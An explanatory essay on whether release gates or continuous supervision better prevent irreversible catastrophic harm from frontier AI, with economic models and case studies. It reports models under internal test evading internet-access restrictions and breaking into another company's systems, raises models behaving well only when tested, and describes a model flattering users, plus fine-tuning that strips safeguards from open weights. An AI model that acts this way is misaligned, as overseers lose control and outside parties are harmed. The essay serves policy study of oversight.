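# Whether ongoing supervision can prevent irreversible catastrophic harms from AI

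## Release gates, continuous supervision and the harms in dispute

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time, might cause some irreversible harms. One side in AI policy concludes that a regulator must approve such a model before its developer releases it. The other side would prefer officials to supervise the developer continuously, because a single review before release can miss dangers, and some arise before there is a release to review.

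*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discusses either giving a supervisory authority enforcement powers or requiring licences to release frontier models, and perhaps to develop them. It argues that these models need special rules because dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse once the public has access, and models spread quickly. Who can still act depends on how far a model has spread, so it helps to follow one model through its life.

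### One model from training to release

A developer trains a model by running a learning program over text and other data. This produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with a copy of them can run or alter the model. The developer can stop training at any moment, but a government can step in only if it knows about the training run and has legal authority over it. Under the scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), companies would first have to notify the government of planned frontier training runs. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might have to wait for approval, as people who launch rockets or run certain high-risk biological experiments already do.

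Once the model works, the developer's staff start using it to write code, run experiments and help build the next model, usually before anyone outside the company can use it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders have little oversight of this internal use. Harm can already happen at this stage. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models under internal test got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. The developer can still shut everything down at this stage. Some developers have also let in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke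 and colleagues, 2026), independent evaluators "can look and warn, but not stop".

Next, the developer may give a few chosen customers access to the model. It keeps the weights and can close any customer's account. Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a handful of partners, and the Trump administration asked OpenAI to restrict its release of GPT-5.6, according to a CNBC report that ChinaTechNews (2026) carried as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*. CNBC's sources said the administration had also begun to dictate which companies get access, a choice developers had previously made.

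With public hosted access, anyone can use the model while the weights stay on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers. The developer can look for misuse, ban a user, retrain the model or switch it off for everybody. A court or regulator with the legal power can order any of these measures, but none of them can retract an answer that a user has already received.

An open-weight release removes nearly all of those options. Once people have downloaded the weights, the police may catch some users, but nobody can reach all the copies. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, write that developers will generally have no oversight of open-weight chatbots that other people deploy. Those people can also remove the built-in restrictions by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further). Manheim and Homewood ask for an argument for such releases, for instance that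 the foreseeable misuse is small compared with the benefits of open development, but they do not conclude that the releases are wrong.

Developers need not follow this order. Internal use continues after release, and a developer can publish weights without a limited-access stage. If someone steals the weights during internal use, the model goes straight to something like an open-weight release without the company having decided to release it.

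### What the two arrangements are

A release gate is a rule that a developer may not release a model until a reviewer has cleared it. Release gates are a form of approval regulation, which Carpenter (2024) defines as regulation that combines a minimum of experiments with a government licence that depends, partly or fully, on those experiments. The usual comparison is with new medicines in the United States, which companies may not sell until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves them. Carpenter doubts that a simple copy of this system would suit frontier AI, because the harms are too uncertain for anyone to give them reliable probabilities and the regulated product is hard to define. If a developer adjusts a hosted model every few weeks, for example, somebody has to decide which adjustments count as a new model that needs a new clearance.

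Lawmakers also have to decide at what stage a developer needs approval. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of how American courts might treat AI laws, describes approval as clearing a product for development, which would come much earlier than release. If only public release requires approval, the developer can give an unreviewed model to any number of partner companies. Requiring approval for every kind of release would cover those partners but not the developer's internal use.

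Continuous supervision means standing oversight of a developer by officials who have broad access to information and discretion over what to examine. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, traces the approach to banking, where supervisors read internal documents, interview employees at all levels and evaluate new products before they go to market. In Wills's version for AI, supervisors who found a serious risk could delay a release, require changes to the system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. No company could do certain things, such as training a frontier model with more than a set amount of computing power, without submitting to supervision. This ban is also a kind of gate, which a company passes by accepting oversight, regardless of what any particular model later proves able to do.

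The definition of continuous supervision depends less on what supervisors do each day than on whether they have legal authority to halt training, internal use, release or continued access. Without that authority, officials could have a desk in the developer's office and a login to every system and still be unable to prevent harm.

### How often someone looks, and what happens if nobody objects

Release gates and continuous supervision can differ in two independent ways. One is whether someone checks the model once or continuously, and the other is whether the model is released or withheld if nobody objects. Either checking schedule can be combined with either default, but people often argue about gates and supervision as though they were two ends of one scale.

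| | Nothing happens until someone says yes | It goes ahead unless someone says stop |
|---|---|---|
| One look | New medicine: no sales in the United States before the FDA approves it | Voluntary US review of frontier models: officials get up to 30 days with a model, and the developer may then release it |
| Standing watch | Rocket launch: controllers follow the countdown, and a single "no-go" holds it | Stock exchange: trading runs until prices cross a limit fixed in advance, and then the exchange halts it |

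Rosenbacke and colleagues use the rocket and the stock exchange as examples. The US review comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which the White House issued in June 2026. The law firm Taft summarises the terms in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Developers who take part give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before it goes to "trusted partners", and the order expressly creates no mandatory licence or preclearance.

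On paper, then, the review belongs in the top right, but it may not stay there in practice. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) suggests by its title that much about the review is unsettled, and as of mid-October the administration had not published the framework that would let outsiders judge it. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the review would leave out a class of open models, a gap that matters most to this dispute because an open release is the hardest kind to undo.

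The usual debate compares the top left of the table, where a single review must approve the release, with the bottom right, where supervision is continuous and releases go ahead by default. Because these positions differ on both questions, a good argument about one can be mistaken for an argument about the other. If a single review misses dangers that emerge later, that is a reason to review more often, but it doesn't support allowing releases by default. Nobody can recall published weights, which is a reason to require approval before release but doesn't show that one review is enough. A regulator could take the bottom-left position, supervising all year and holding a veto over each release. Neither argument counts against this position, though it would be the most demanding of the four, since the regulator would need both staff for continuous supervision and the authority to hold up every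 launch.

Supervision can also prevent harm before a model is released. If a supervisor with the power to stop releases learns in March that a model due out in May can help design a pathogen, it can forbid the release even without a gate. The two defaults lead to different outcomes when officials fail to act in time, for example because they are short of staff or have seen something odd and are still undecided at the launch date. A gate keeps the model unreleased, and the public loses whatever good it would have done in the meantime. Under a rule that lets releases go ahead, the model comes out. Officials can order the developer to withdraw a hosted model a week later and limit the damage, but if the developer has published the weights, the order comes too late. Whether it is worse to hold back a safe model or release a dangerous one depends on the consequences of each mistake, which vary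 with the harm in question.

### Irreversible harm and catastrophic harm

The law scholar Sunstein (2006) observes in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that many treaties and statutes single out risks that are potentially irreversible or catastrophic. These are different properties, and many harms have only one of them.

Sunstein (2008) notes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. He finds two more useful meanings in environmental policy. In economics, a step is irreversible when it closes off choices that people may want once they know more, so it can be worth paying to keep those choices open. The ethical meaning concerns the loss of something distinctive that no other good can replace, such as a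 species.

Both meanings apply to AI. A developer that publishes weights can no longer withhold them, even if no one is ever harmed. If people die because of how someone uses them, the loss is also irreversible in the ethical sense.

Catastrophic refers to size. Anderljung and colleagues have in mind significant physical harm, or the disruption of key functions of society on a global scale. The two properties can come separately or together:

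- *Irreversible only.* An AI agent posts one patient's psychiatric records online. Thousands of people read them, and nobody can make them forget. It is a grave harm to the patient and no catastrophe.
- *Catastrophic only.* An AI-assisted cyberattack freezes bank payments across several continents for a week. The losses are enormous, but engineers restore the systems from backups and governments compensate most of the victims. (A longer outage would start to kill people, and those deaths would be irreversible.)
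- *Both.* A group uses a model's help to make and release a contagious pathogen that kills millions.

In the pathogen case, the point of no return, the last moment at which someone could still prevent the harm, may come long before the harm. If the developer published the model's weights, its last chance to deny the group the model's help was the day of publication, perhaps years before anyone fell ill. If the group used a hosted model, the developer's last chance came just before the model supplied the final piece of help the group needed. Police or health authorities might still stop the group afterwards, but the AI regulator would have no part in that. Rosenbacke and colleagues state the general rule that when nobody can reverse a decision, control is meaningful only if someone can prevent or constrain the decision before its consequences become effectively irreversible.

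By contrast, a supervisor who responds to the bank attack two days late still limits the damage, though a faster response would limit it more.

### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight. By control they mean operational measures that act before or during deployment, such as a programmed limit, a sealed test environment or a shutdown procedure. Oversight, as they define it, happens at the level of management and policy, after the event, or both. They use "supervision" for control and oversight together, which is broader than the continuous supervision of a developer by officials.

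On these definitions, a review before release and a supervisor's reading of internal logs are both oversight, but neither prevents anything by itself. Manheim and Homewood give the example of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The testers may discover that the model gives dangerous help, but somebody then has to fix it or keep it from the public. They argue that all preventive oversight needs a control to act through. A regulator's refusal takes effect because the weights stay on a locked server, or because an engineer cuts off the users. Once the developer has published the weights, the regulator can still refuse, but nobody can cut off access to the model.

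Oversight after the event has its uses, and Manheim and Homewood list several. It gives managers a reason to be careful, it helps a company to avoid repeating a failure, and it warns other companies. Sometimes it even repairs the damage, as when a bank catches a fraud in time to reverse the payment. For irreversible harm that last use disappears. A rough measure that they suggest for supervision makes the point in numbers:

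*effectiveness = coverage × detection × remediation*

Suppose, using invented figures, that a monitoring system covers 90% of a model's use, catches 80% of the dangerous cases within that, and lets staff remedy half of what it catches. The overall remediation rate is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36%. If staff discover each case only after an irreversible harm, they can't remedy any of them, and the rate falls to zero. Raising coverage or the detection rate to 100% wouldn't help unless the system also detected cases earlier.

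How early a control must act depends on the speed of the people as well as the machines. Manheim and Homewood warn that harm can arrive faster than the control can react. When a human is part of the control, the reaction time includes the time that person needs to understand what is happening, which can be long. In the OpenAI incident, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July.

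## Why irreversible harm favours checking first

In the 1970s, economists studying land use worked out why an irreversible step calls for more caution than an ordinary one. A government that leaves a valley wild this year can still flood it for a reservoir next year, but once the valley is flooded, the government can't restore it. Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, and much of the case for a release gate depends on this similarity.

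### The value of waiting

When someone doesn't know how an irreversible step will turn out but will know more later, waiting has a value of its own, because they can still choose either way once they know more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, both reached this result. Arrow and Fisher called this value quasi-option value. Henry's example was a motorway around Paris that threatened public forests.

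Fisher and Hanemann (1985) set out the argument in *Quasi-Option Value* as a choice over two periods, which fits a developer that could publish a model's weights either today or in three months. In an example with invented figures, publishing today brings a benefit of 10 over the three months. After that, there is a 90% chance that the model is harmless and brings a further benefit of 60, and a 10% chance that it is dangerous and does harm of 400. Three months of testing would show which it is.

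- *Publish today:* 10 + 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 400 = 24
- *Wait, and publish only if the model proves harmless:* 0.9 × 60 = 54

Waiting is worth 30 more than publishing today because it gives up the early benefit of 10 but avoids an expected loss of 40. An analyst who forgot about the testing would miss that 40, which is the quasi-option value. They would calculate that publishing in three months regardless of the danger is worth 54 − 40, or 14, on average, against 24 for publishing today, and so would publish today. Fisher and Hanemann describe this as a common error in cost-benefit analysis, in which people use an average for something they will know before they have to decide.

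The result depends on the developer being unable to take the weights back. Suppose it offers the same model as a hosted service, a dangerous model would do harm of 20 in the first three months, and the developer would then switch it off. Releasing today is now worth 10 + 54 − 0.1 × 20, or 62, so releasing the model and watching it is better than waiting when the developer has an off switch and harm builds up slowly. If the dangerous model could do the full 400 of harm within three months, for instance by helping someone build a weapon, the off switch would not help and the value of releasing today would fall back to 24.

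Irreversibility alone doesn't settle the matter either. If three months of use were worth 50 instead of 10, publishing today would be worth 64, and the developer should go ahead even though it could never recall the weights. Fisher and Hanemann quote Arrow and Fisher's point that an irreversible act may still be the right one once its reduced benefits have been weighed against its costs.

Waiting is also worthwhile only if someone learns something from it. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, notes that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. A gate that made every developer wait three months while nobody tested anything would lose the 10 and gain nothing.

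A good objection is that people might be able to learn about a model's dangers only by releasing it. Fisher and Hanemann accept that the case for checking first changes when only the act provides the information. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, which is a reason to do some drilling, but botanists can study the medicinal plants in a forest without felling it. AI seems to involve both situations. Testers can learn a lot from a model on a locked server, but some uses and failures probably show up only when many people have access.

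Even then, a limited release may be enough to learn from. An oil company drills a few exploratory wells before it develops the whole field, and a developer can give a few customers hosted access before it publishes anything. The objection therefore supports gradual, monitored release much more than it supports publishing the weights immediately.

The 1974 results covered all-or-nothing choices, or benefits that rise in a straight line with the size of the step. Publishing weights is close to all-or-nothing, but how many customers to let in is a matter of degree, and some later economists doubted that the results held widely for choices like that. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that they do. They define the effect as holding when more informative future news moves the best first step closer to whichever step leaves the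 most freedom later. They found two exceptions and judged both to be rather special.

### Why a bill afterwards is not enough

Option value concerns what is best for everyone, but a developer deciding for itself gets the benefits of release and bears only part of the harm. Courts normally correct this by making people pay for the damage they cause, so a defender of light regulation might ask why AI developers need any further rules.

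*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares the threat of a lawsuit after an accident with safety rules that apply beforehand. The choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay in full, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. For AI, the first and last of these favour lawsuits. A developer usually knows its model better than an official does, and can pick the cheapest precaution if it expects to bear the cost of an accident. Courts act only when someone has been hurt, whereas a regulator also has to review many harmless models.

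Companies' limited ability to pay for harm is a strong reason to check first rather than rely on liability afterwards. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies injurers whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Imagine a company worth $50 billion with a model that has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected bill is only $500 million. If a $2 billion fix would remove the danger, the public would want the company to buy it, but the company would be better off taking the risk. If the possible damage were $10 trillion, the expected damage would rise to $100 billion, but the company's expected bill would still be $500 million. Insurance somewhat increases the amount that can be paid, though insurers can run out of money too.

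The developer might also never be sued. If a group builds a weapon with help from weights it downloaded years earlier, someone has to establish which model it used and how much the help mattered. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) finds that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk to the right level, because regulators know too little and the threat of liability is too weak. Using both is generally best. In an earlier version of the 1984 article, Shavell (1983) concluded that the law should directly constrain activities with significant hazards to health or the environment.

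This reasoning supports any rule that acts before the harm, although people sometimes cite it in favour of a gate. It applies equally to a supervisor who orders a fix during training and a reviewer who refuses a release. It does count against supervision that can only impose fines, because a fine also can't take more than the company owns.

### Comparing the costs

Since both arrangements act early, the choice between them depends on how much each one catches and what it costs. A simple model needs six quantities. *p* is the chance that a model is dangerous and *L* is the loss if it does its harm, so *pL* is the expected loss with no safeguard at all. *s* is the chance that a review before release catches a dangerous model. *q* is the chance that supervision stops it before the point of no return. *C* is the cost of the gate, meaning delay and the wrongful refusal of safe models, and *K*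 is the cost of supervision. The expected costs are:

- *gate alone:* pL(1 − s) + C
- *supervision alone:* pL(1 − q) + K
- *both, if they fail independently:* pL(1 − s)(1 − q) + C + K

This example uses the invented values *pL* = 100, *s* = 0.6, *C* = 20 and *K* = 10. The table gives the result for weak supervisors (*q* = 0.3) and good ones (*q* = 0.8).

| Expected cost | q = 0.3 | q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
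| Gate alone | 60 | 60 |
| Supervision alone | 80 | 30 |
| Both, independent failures | 58 | 38 |
| Both, failures overlapping as much as possible | 70 | 50 |

When supervisors are weak, the gate alone leads to a much smaller total loss than supervision alone, and using both is only slightly better than the gate alone. When supervisors are good, supervision alone leads to the smallest loss, because a gate would add more loss than it prevents. Between these cases, when *q* is between 0.25 and about 0.67, using both is best. At *q* = 0.5, the total loss is 60 with either one alone and 50 with both.

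Irreversibility affects the result through *q*, which may be high for a hosted model whose harm builds up slowly. For an open-weight release, *q* is only the chance that supervisors spot the danger and forbid publication in time. If supervisors could act only after publication, *q* would be zero, and supervision alone would lead to a loss of 110, which is worse than having no safeguard.

A catastrophe is represented by a larger *L*. If the loss is ten times as large, everything else stays the same and the supervisors are good, the total expected loss is 420 with the gate alone, 210 with supervision alone, and 110 with both. Adding the gate to supervision now reduces the total by 100, though it wasn't worth adding at the smaller scale. In general, a gate is worth adding to existing supervision whenever *pL* × *s*(1 − *q*) is greater than *C*, so if the stakes are high enough, even a mediocre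 review is worth adding to good supervision. This argument supports adding the gate while keeping the supervisors.

The formula for using both safeguards multiplies their chances of failure, which is correct only if the failures are independent, and they may well not be. Reviewers and supervisors would probably use many of the same tests and rely on the same company's records, and a model that behaves well whenever it is tested could fool both. In the worst case, the weaker safeguard misses everything that the stronger one misses. The chance that both fail then rises from 0.28 to 0.4 at *q* = 0.3, and from 0.08 to 0.2 at *q* = 0.8. Using both then always costs more than using the better one alone, as the bottom row of the table shows.

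With weak supervisors, a small overlap in failures is enough to change the ranking. If the failures are independent, these supervisors have a 70% chance of missing a dangerous model that the review has already missed. If that chance rises to 75%, the combination costs 60, the same as the gate alone. But supervisors who see training and internal use might be good at catching exactly what a review misses. If the failures overlapped as little as possible at *q* = 0.3, the combination would cost only 40. So it matters a lot whether the two sets of officials look at different things.

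The formulas also wrongly treat the six quantities as fixed. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that a company which will need approval for its next product has a reason to test more and to stay on good terms with the regulator. That would lower *p*. They also observe that most of the cost of gatekeeping comes from the experiments before the decision, so *C* depends largely on which tests the law requires. A longer review would presumably raise both *s* and *C*. Supervision can also be expensive. Government agencies in the United States employed over 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022, according to figures that Carpenter and Ezell cite.

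### Two arguments for a gate in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a check before release that his own company's Claude models would have to pass. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the United States regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Developers would have to submit models above a threshold of computing power to testing by a government agency or by private bodies that the government authorises and inspects. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. If a model did badly, the government could block or reverse its release. Officials could use this power only for those four risks, and the law would need protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Developers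 would also have to secure their models' weights and report serious incidents promptly.

Amodei had previously held back from proposals like this. In 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take, and a law written then might have produced paperwork while missing the real dangers. Anthropic supported transparency laws in the meantime, hoping they would provide evidence for better-targeted rules. By mid-2026 Amodei thought this evidence was available, above all in the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The option-value argument applies to legislation here because waiting made sense only while people learned something from it. Amodei also accepts that harsher measures may become necessary if models come to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes.

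A regulator with the power to reverse a release can withdraw hosted access but can't recall published weights, so for those it has only the power to block release. The plan also misses much of the automated research, one of the four risks, because that research would happen through internal use, which a power over deployment doesn't cover.

Anthropic has a commercial interest here too, since a large company can afford tests that might keep smaller rivals out of the market. That is a good reason to be careful about who writes the standards, but it doesn't affect whether the reasoning about irreversible harm is correct.

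Other advocates of mandatory audits before deployment have argued from competition. A developer that suspects its model is unsafe falls behind its competitors if it alone delays, which helps explain why even a well-meaning developer that is fully convinced it should wait might not. A rule that binds all the large developers removes that disadvantage. Under this proposal, an outside body sets the safety standard, each developer has to produce evidence that its model meets the standard, and an independent auditor checks the evidence. The rule would begin with the ten or twelve largest developers. The argument works only among the companies the rule covers, so a competitor in a country with no such rule would still gain from their delay.

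### What drug approval has that AI lacks

Carpenter and Ezell ask what makes approval work for medicines, and whether the same conditions hold for frontier AI. A drug regulator deals with a molecule, which is the same in every pill. It knows which companies are developing new drugs, and companies must register a drug before they try it on people, so it can see that tests are taking place. It also knows roughly what harms to look for. Researchers have studied liver damage from medicines for decades, for example, and can estimate how likely it is. Finally, an unapproved medicine is hard to sell widely, partly because doctors won't prescribe it and insurers won't pay for it.

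Frontier AI fits this picture badly, partly because the product is hard to define and the harms are too uncertain for reliable probabilities. Evidence about one version of a model also may not apply to the next, since fine-tuning or new software around the model can alter the risk. Testers have no well-established indicator of catastrophic risk. A model that is refused approval is also more dangerous than a refused drug, because its weights are still valuable to a thief, while hardly anyone would want to steal the drug. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval for large training runs as well as for releases.

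They think the two most serious obstacles are enforcing the rules and measuring the risk. Their own paper partly answers the enforcement problem. Training a frontier model takes a lot of computing power, so the companies that run data centres may notice a training run that its developer hasn't reported. High costs may also keep the number of developers small. But algorithms keep getting more efficient, which lets smaller organisations build capable models and makes any fixed threshold of computing power less effective. In any case, these problems affect supervision just as much, since officials can't supervise a laboratory they don't know about.

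The other difficulties do affect a gate more than supervision. A gate needs a rule for when a changed model counts as new, whereas a supervisor can follow the changes week by week. Only the review can justify the delay a gate causes. If no test can pick out a dangerous model, *s* is zero and, in the example above, the total loss is 120 with the gate and 100 with doing nothing. Someone who believes that current tests are nearly worthless should therefore oppose a gate, unless it would push developers to invent better tests.

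Carpenter and Ezell don't think these problems make approval regulation impossible for AI. Drug approval in the United States took most of a century to develop. Vaccines needed something like approval before sale from 1902, but for other medicines the law of 1906 only let officials inspect products already on the market and remove bad ones. Officials began reviewing these medicines before sale in the 1930s, and companies didn't have to prove that their drugs worked until after 1962. Each step drew on better pharmacology and statistics, and often followed a crisis. AI regulation might likewise start with reporting rules and become stricter as testing improves.

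This path relies on surviving the crises, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge. If the most severe risks materialise while regulators are still learning, it may be hard to recover, so the most catastrophic risks may call for stricter rules from the start. This concession narrows the disagreement considerably, because checking first still looks unsuitable for frontier AI in general but much more defensible for a few dangers that are too severe to learn about by experience.

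Drug regulation also offers some evidence about relying on checks after release. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new medicines that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies (31%) and had submitted another 8 for review. A likely explanation is that a company has less reason to hurry once it can sell its drug. The FDA was not supervising these companies continuously, so the figures are weak evidence about *q*, but they suggest that a regulator gives up some leverage when it approves a product.

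### When delay is irreversible too

Sunstein argues in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that precautions can also cause irreversible losses. This complicates arguments for precaution based on irreversibility. If delaying a model's approval means that researchers find a treatment a year later, some patients will die in the meantime, and approving the model afterwards won't bring them back. The option-value argument therefore has to count irreversible losses from precaution as well as those from AI.

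Amodei's essay shows how long required checks can delay a product. A new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process in the United States or Europe. Amodei wants those regulators to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some slow experiments, and expects that otherwise the number of new treatments will overwhelm the system. He also wants AI models to have to pass checks first. The two positions are compatible, but the delays in medicine show how slow checks on AI could become.

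A gate for models need not take that long. The voluntary American review described earlier lasts up to 30 days, roughly a ninetieth of the time a drug takes. During a month's delay the public can still use the previous generation of models, so it loses only the new model's improvements. Wrongful refusals are more serious because they can last indefinitely. In the worked example with weak supervisors, the gate remains better than supervision as long as *C* is below 40, twice the assumed figure. A gate that took years could easily push *C* above that.

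Some supporters of precaution would avoid weighing costs and benefits when nobody can put a probability on the outcomes, which is known as Knightian uncertainty. They recommend the maximin rule, which is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. An article on the law and security site Lawfare applies this rule to AI and concludes that regulation which reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe is better than waiting until someone can quantify the costs and benefits. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* accepts that such uncertainty is real and may well apply to AI, but describes maximin as tempting and open to serious problems. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it will probably make people worse off. He allows four exceptions, including when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, though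 ordinary cost-benefit analysis may favour eliminating those cases anyway.

Maximin is also a poor argument for a gate. A review with *s* = 0.6 lets through four in ten dangerous models, so the worst case remains possible. Only a ban on release would rule that out, and a ban has its own terrible worst case, such as a pandemic that a withheld model could have helped to stop.

A regulator who can't estimate *p*, the chance that a model is dangerous, can still calculate how large it must be for the gate to be better than no safeguard. If the loss is 10,000, and *s* and *C* are as before, *p* must exceed 1 in 300. Officials may be unable to say whether *p* is 1% or 10% but still agree that it is above that threshold. If they can't agree even on that, they can't use the formula to decide whether the gate is better.

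A regulator that wrongly refuses an open-weight release can approve it next month and stop the losses from growing, but it can't undo a release that it wrongly approved. It can also reduce the losses from waiting by letting hospitals and laboratories use the model on the developer's servers while it decides whether to approve the open-weight release.

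## Published and stolen weights

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year it published the weights of a different model, gpt-oss-120b. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast the two cases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. By the time they wrote, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. If testers had found a similar fault in it, OpenAI could have deleted its own page for the model, but people who had already downloaded the file would still have had it.

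### Why nobody can recall a copy

Anyone who downloads a file of weights can pass it on, and soon nobody knows how many copies there are or who has them. Taking down the original makes the file harder to find but doesn't affect copies on private computers.

A developer's safeguards don't reliably work on copies of a model that other people run. Some are separate programs that screen a hosted model's inputs and outputs, and someone with their own copy doesn't have to run them. The rest are trained into the weights, and Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can defeat them in any model, so a developer can only hope to make that fine-tuning burdensome. People have already defeated the safeguards in thousands of open text models this way. Altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

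The developer also can't see what people do with their copies, so it learns less about how they use the model than it would from running it as a service. This weakens the argument that a release teaches people about a model's dangers, although outside researchers can study an open model closely.

If the developer discovers a flaw, it can publish a corrected version for careful users to adopt, but anyone who wants the flaw will keep the old one. Licence terms are similarly weak against people who choose to ignore them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence expressly forbids.

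Hosted models are much easier to control than published weights, as an event in June 2026 showed. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide. No company could respond to such a letter by ending all access to published weights.

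### When a developer publishes on purpose

A deliberate open-weight release cannot be reversed once the weights are uploaded, so a reviewer or supervisor has to act before then. In July 2025, the European Union published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code acknowledges that misuse of open models is hard to monitor after release and encourages their developers to concentrate on safeguards, documentation and warnings beforehand.

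Some people think checking open models is pointless, because criminals won't use the version that passes the test. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, replies that people can strip the safeguards from closed models too, and that this is no reason to exempt closed models from review. That seems right, but someone still has to make a stripped version and test it to find out how dangerous it would be.

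Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, it tested how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the model (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers assumed that the attacker had a computing budget of at least a million dollars and could train an existing model further, but couldn't build one like it from scratch. They made a version that hardly ever refused a request, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking. They compared the resulting models with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" danger threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

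The extra training raised the model's biology scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing to answer. Even so, the altered model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four internal tests, by one point, and was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese model that anyone could already download.

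The model improved less at hacking. After the researchers trained it on 264 practice challenges, any improvement on harder, professional-level ones was within the margin of error. In simulated networks that required a sequence of steps, every model they tested scored zero unless it received hints. Most of the failures came from problems that weren't specific to hacking, such as managing time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach.

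OpenAI concluded that the release might add slightly to what people could already do in biology but wouldn't advance the frontier, and it published the weights. The company was judging its own product, although SecureBio's involvement makes the conclusion a little more credible. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge errors that could bias their results in opposite directions. They gave the rival open models no extra training, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. But their training data were limited and their tools simple, so a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. A published model also stays available as those tools improve, so a reviewer has to guess what people will be able to do with it in several years.

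Comparing each new model only to what is already available can also let risk build up over many releases. Suppose that each of ten open releases scores 3 points higher on a test of dangerous abilities than the one before. A reviewer who asks only whether the latest model adds much will approve all ten, and the public will end up with a model that scores 27 points higher than the first. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should consider absolute risk as well as added risk. A gate would need some fixed limit on absolute risk, even if every step towards it looked harmless.

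### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer could also try to make a model that has little dangerous knowledge for an attacker to bring out. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch. The models were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and each learned from 550 billion tokens, or fragments of text. For some models, the researchers first removed documents that seemed to contain knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a second program in the final stage to keep some of the harmless documents that the list would have removed. The filtering took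 less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout. In earlier work, safeguards that developers add after the main training had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, which can accidentally weaken those safeguards, didn't restore the knowledge.

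These results are encouraging, but a reviewer couldn't treat a filtered model as safe. When the researchers gave a filtered model the relevant passage, it could use the information well. Another safeguard made the models worse at using such passages, but nothing they tried withstood further training combined with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the passage may not gain much from having a model read it.

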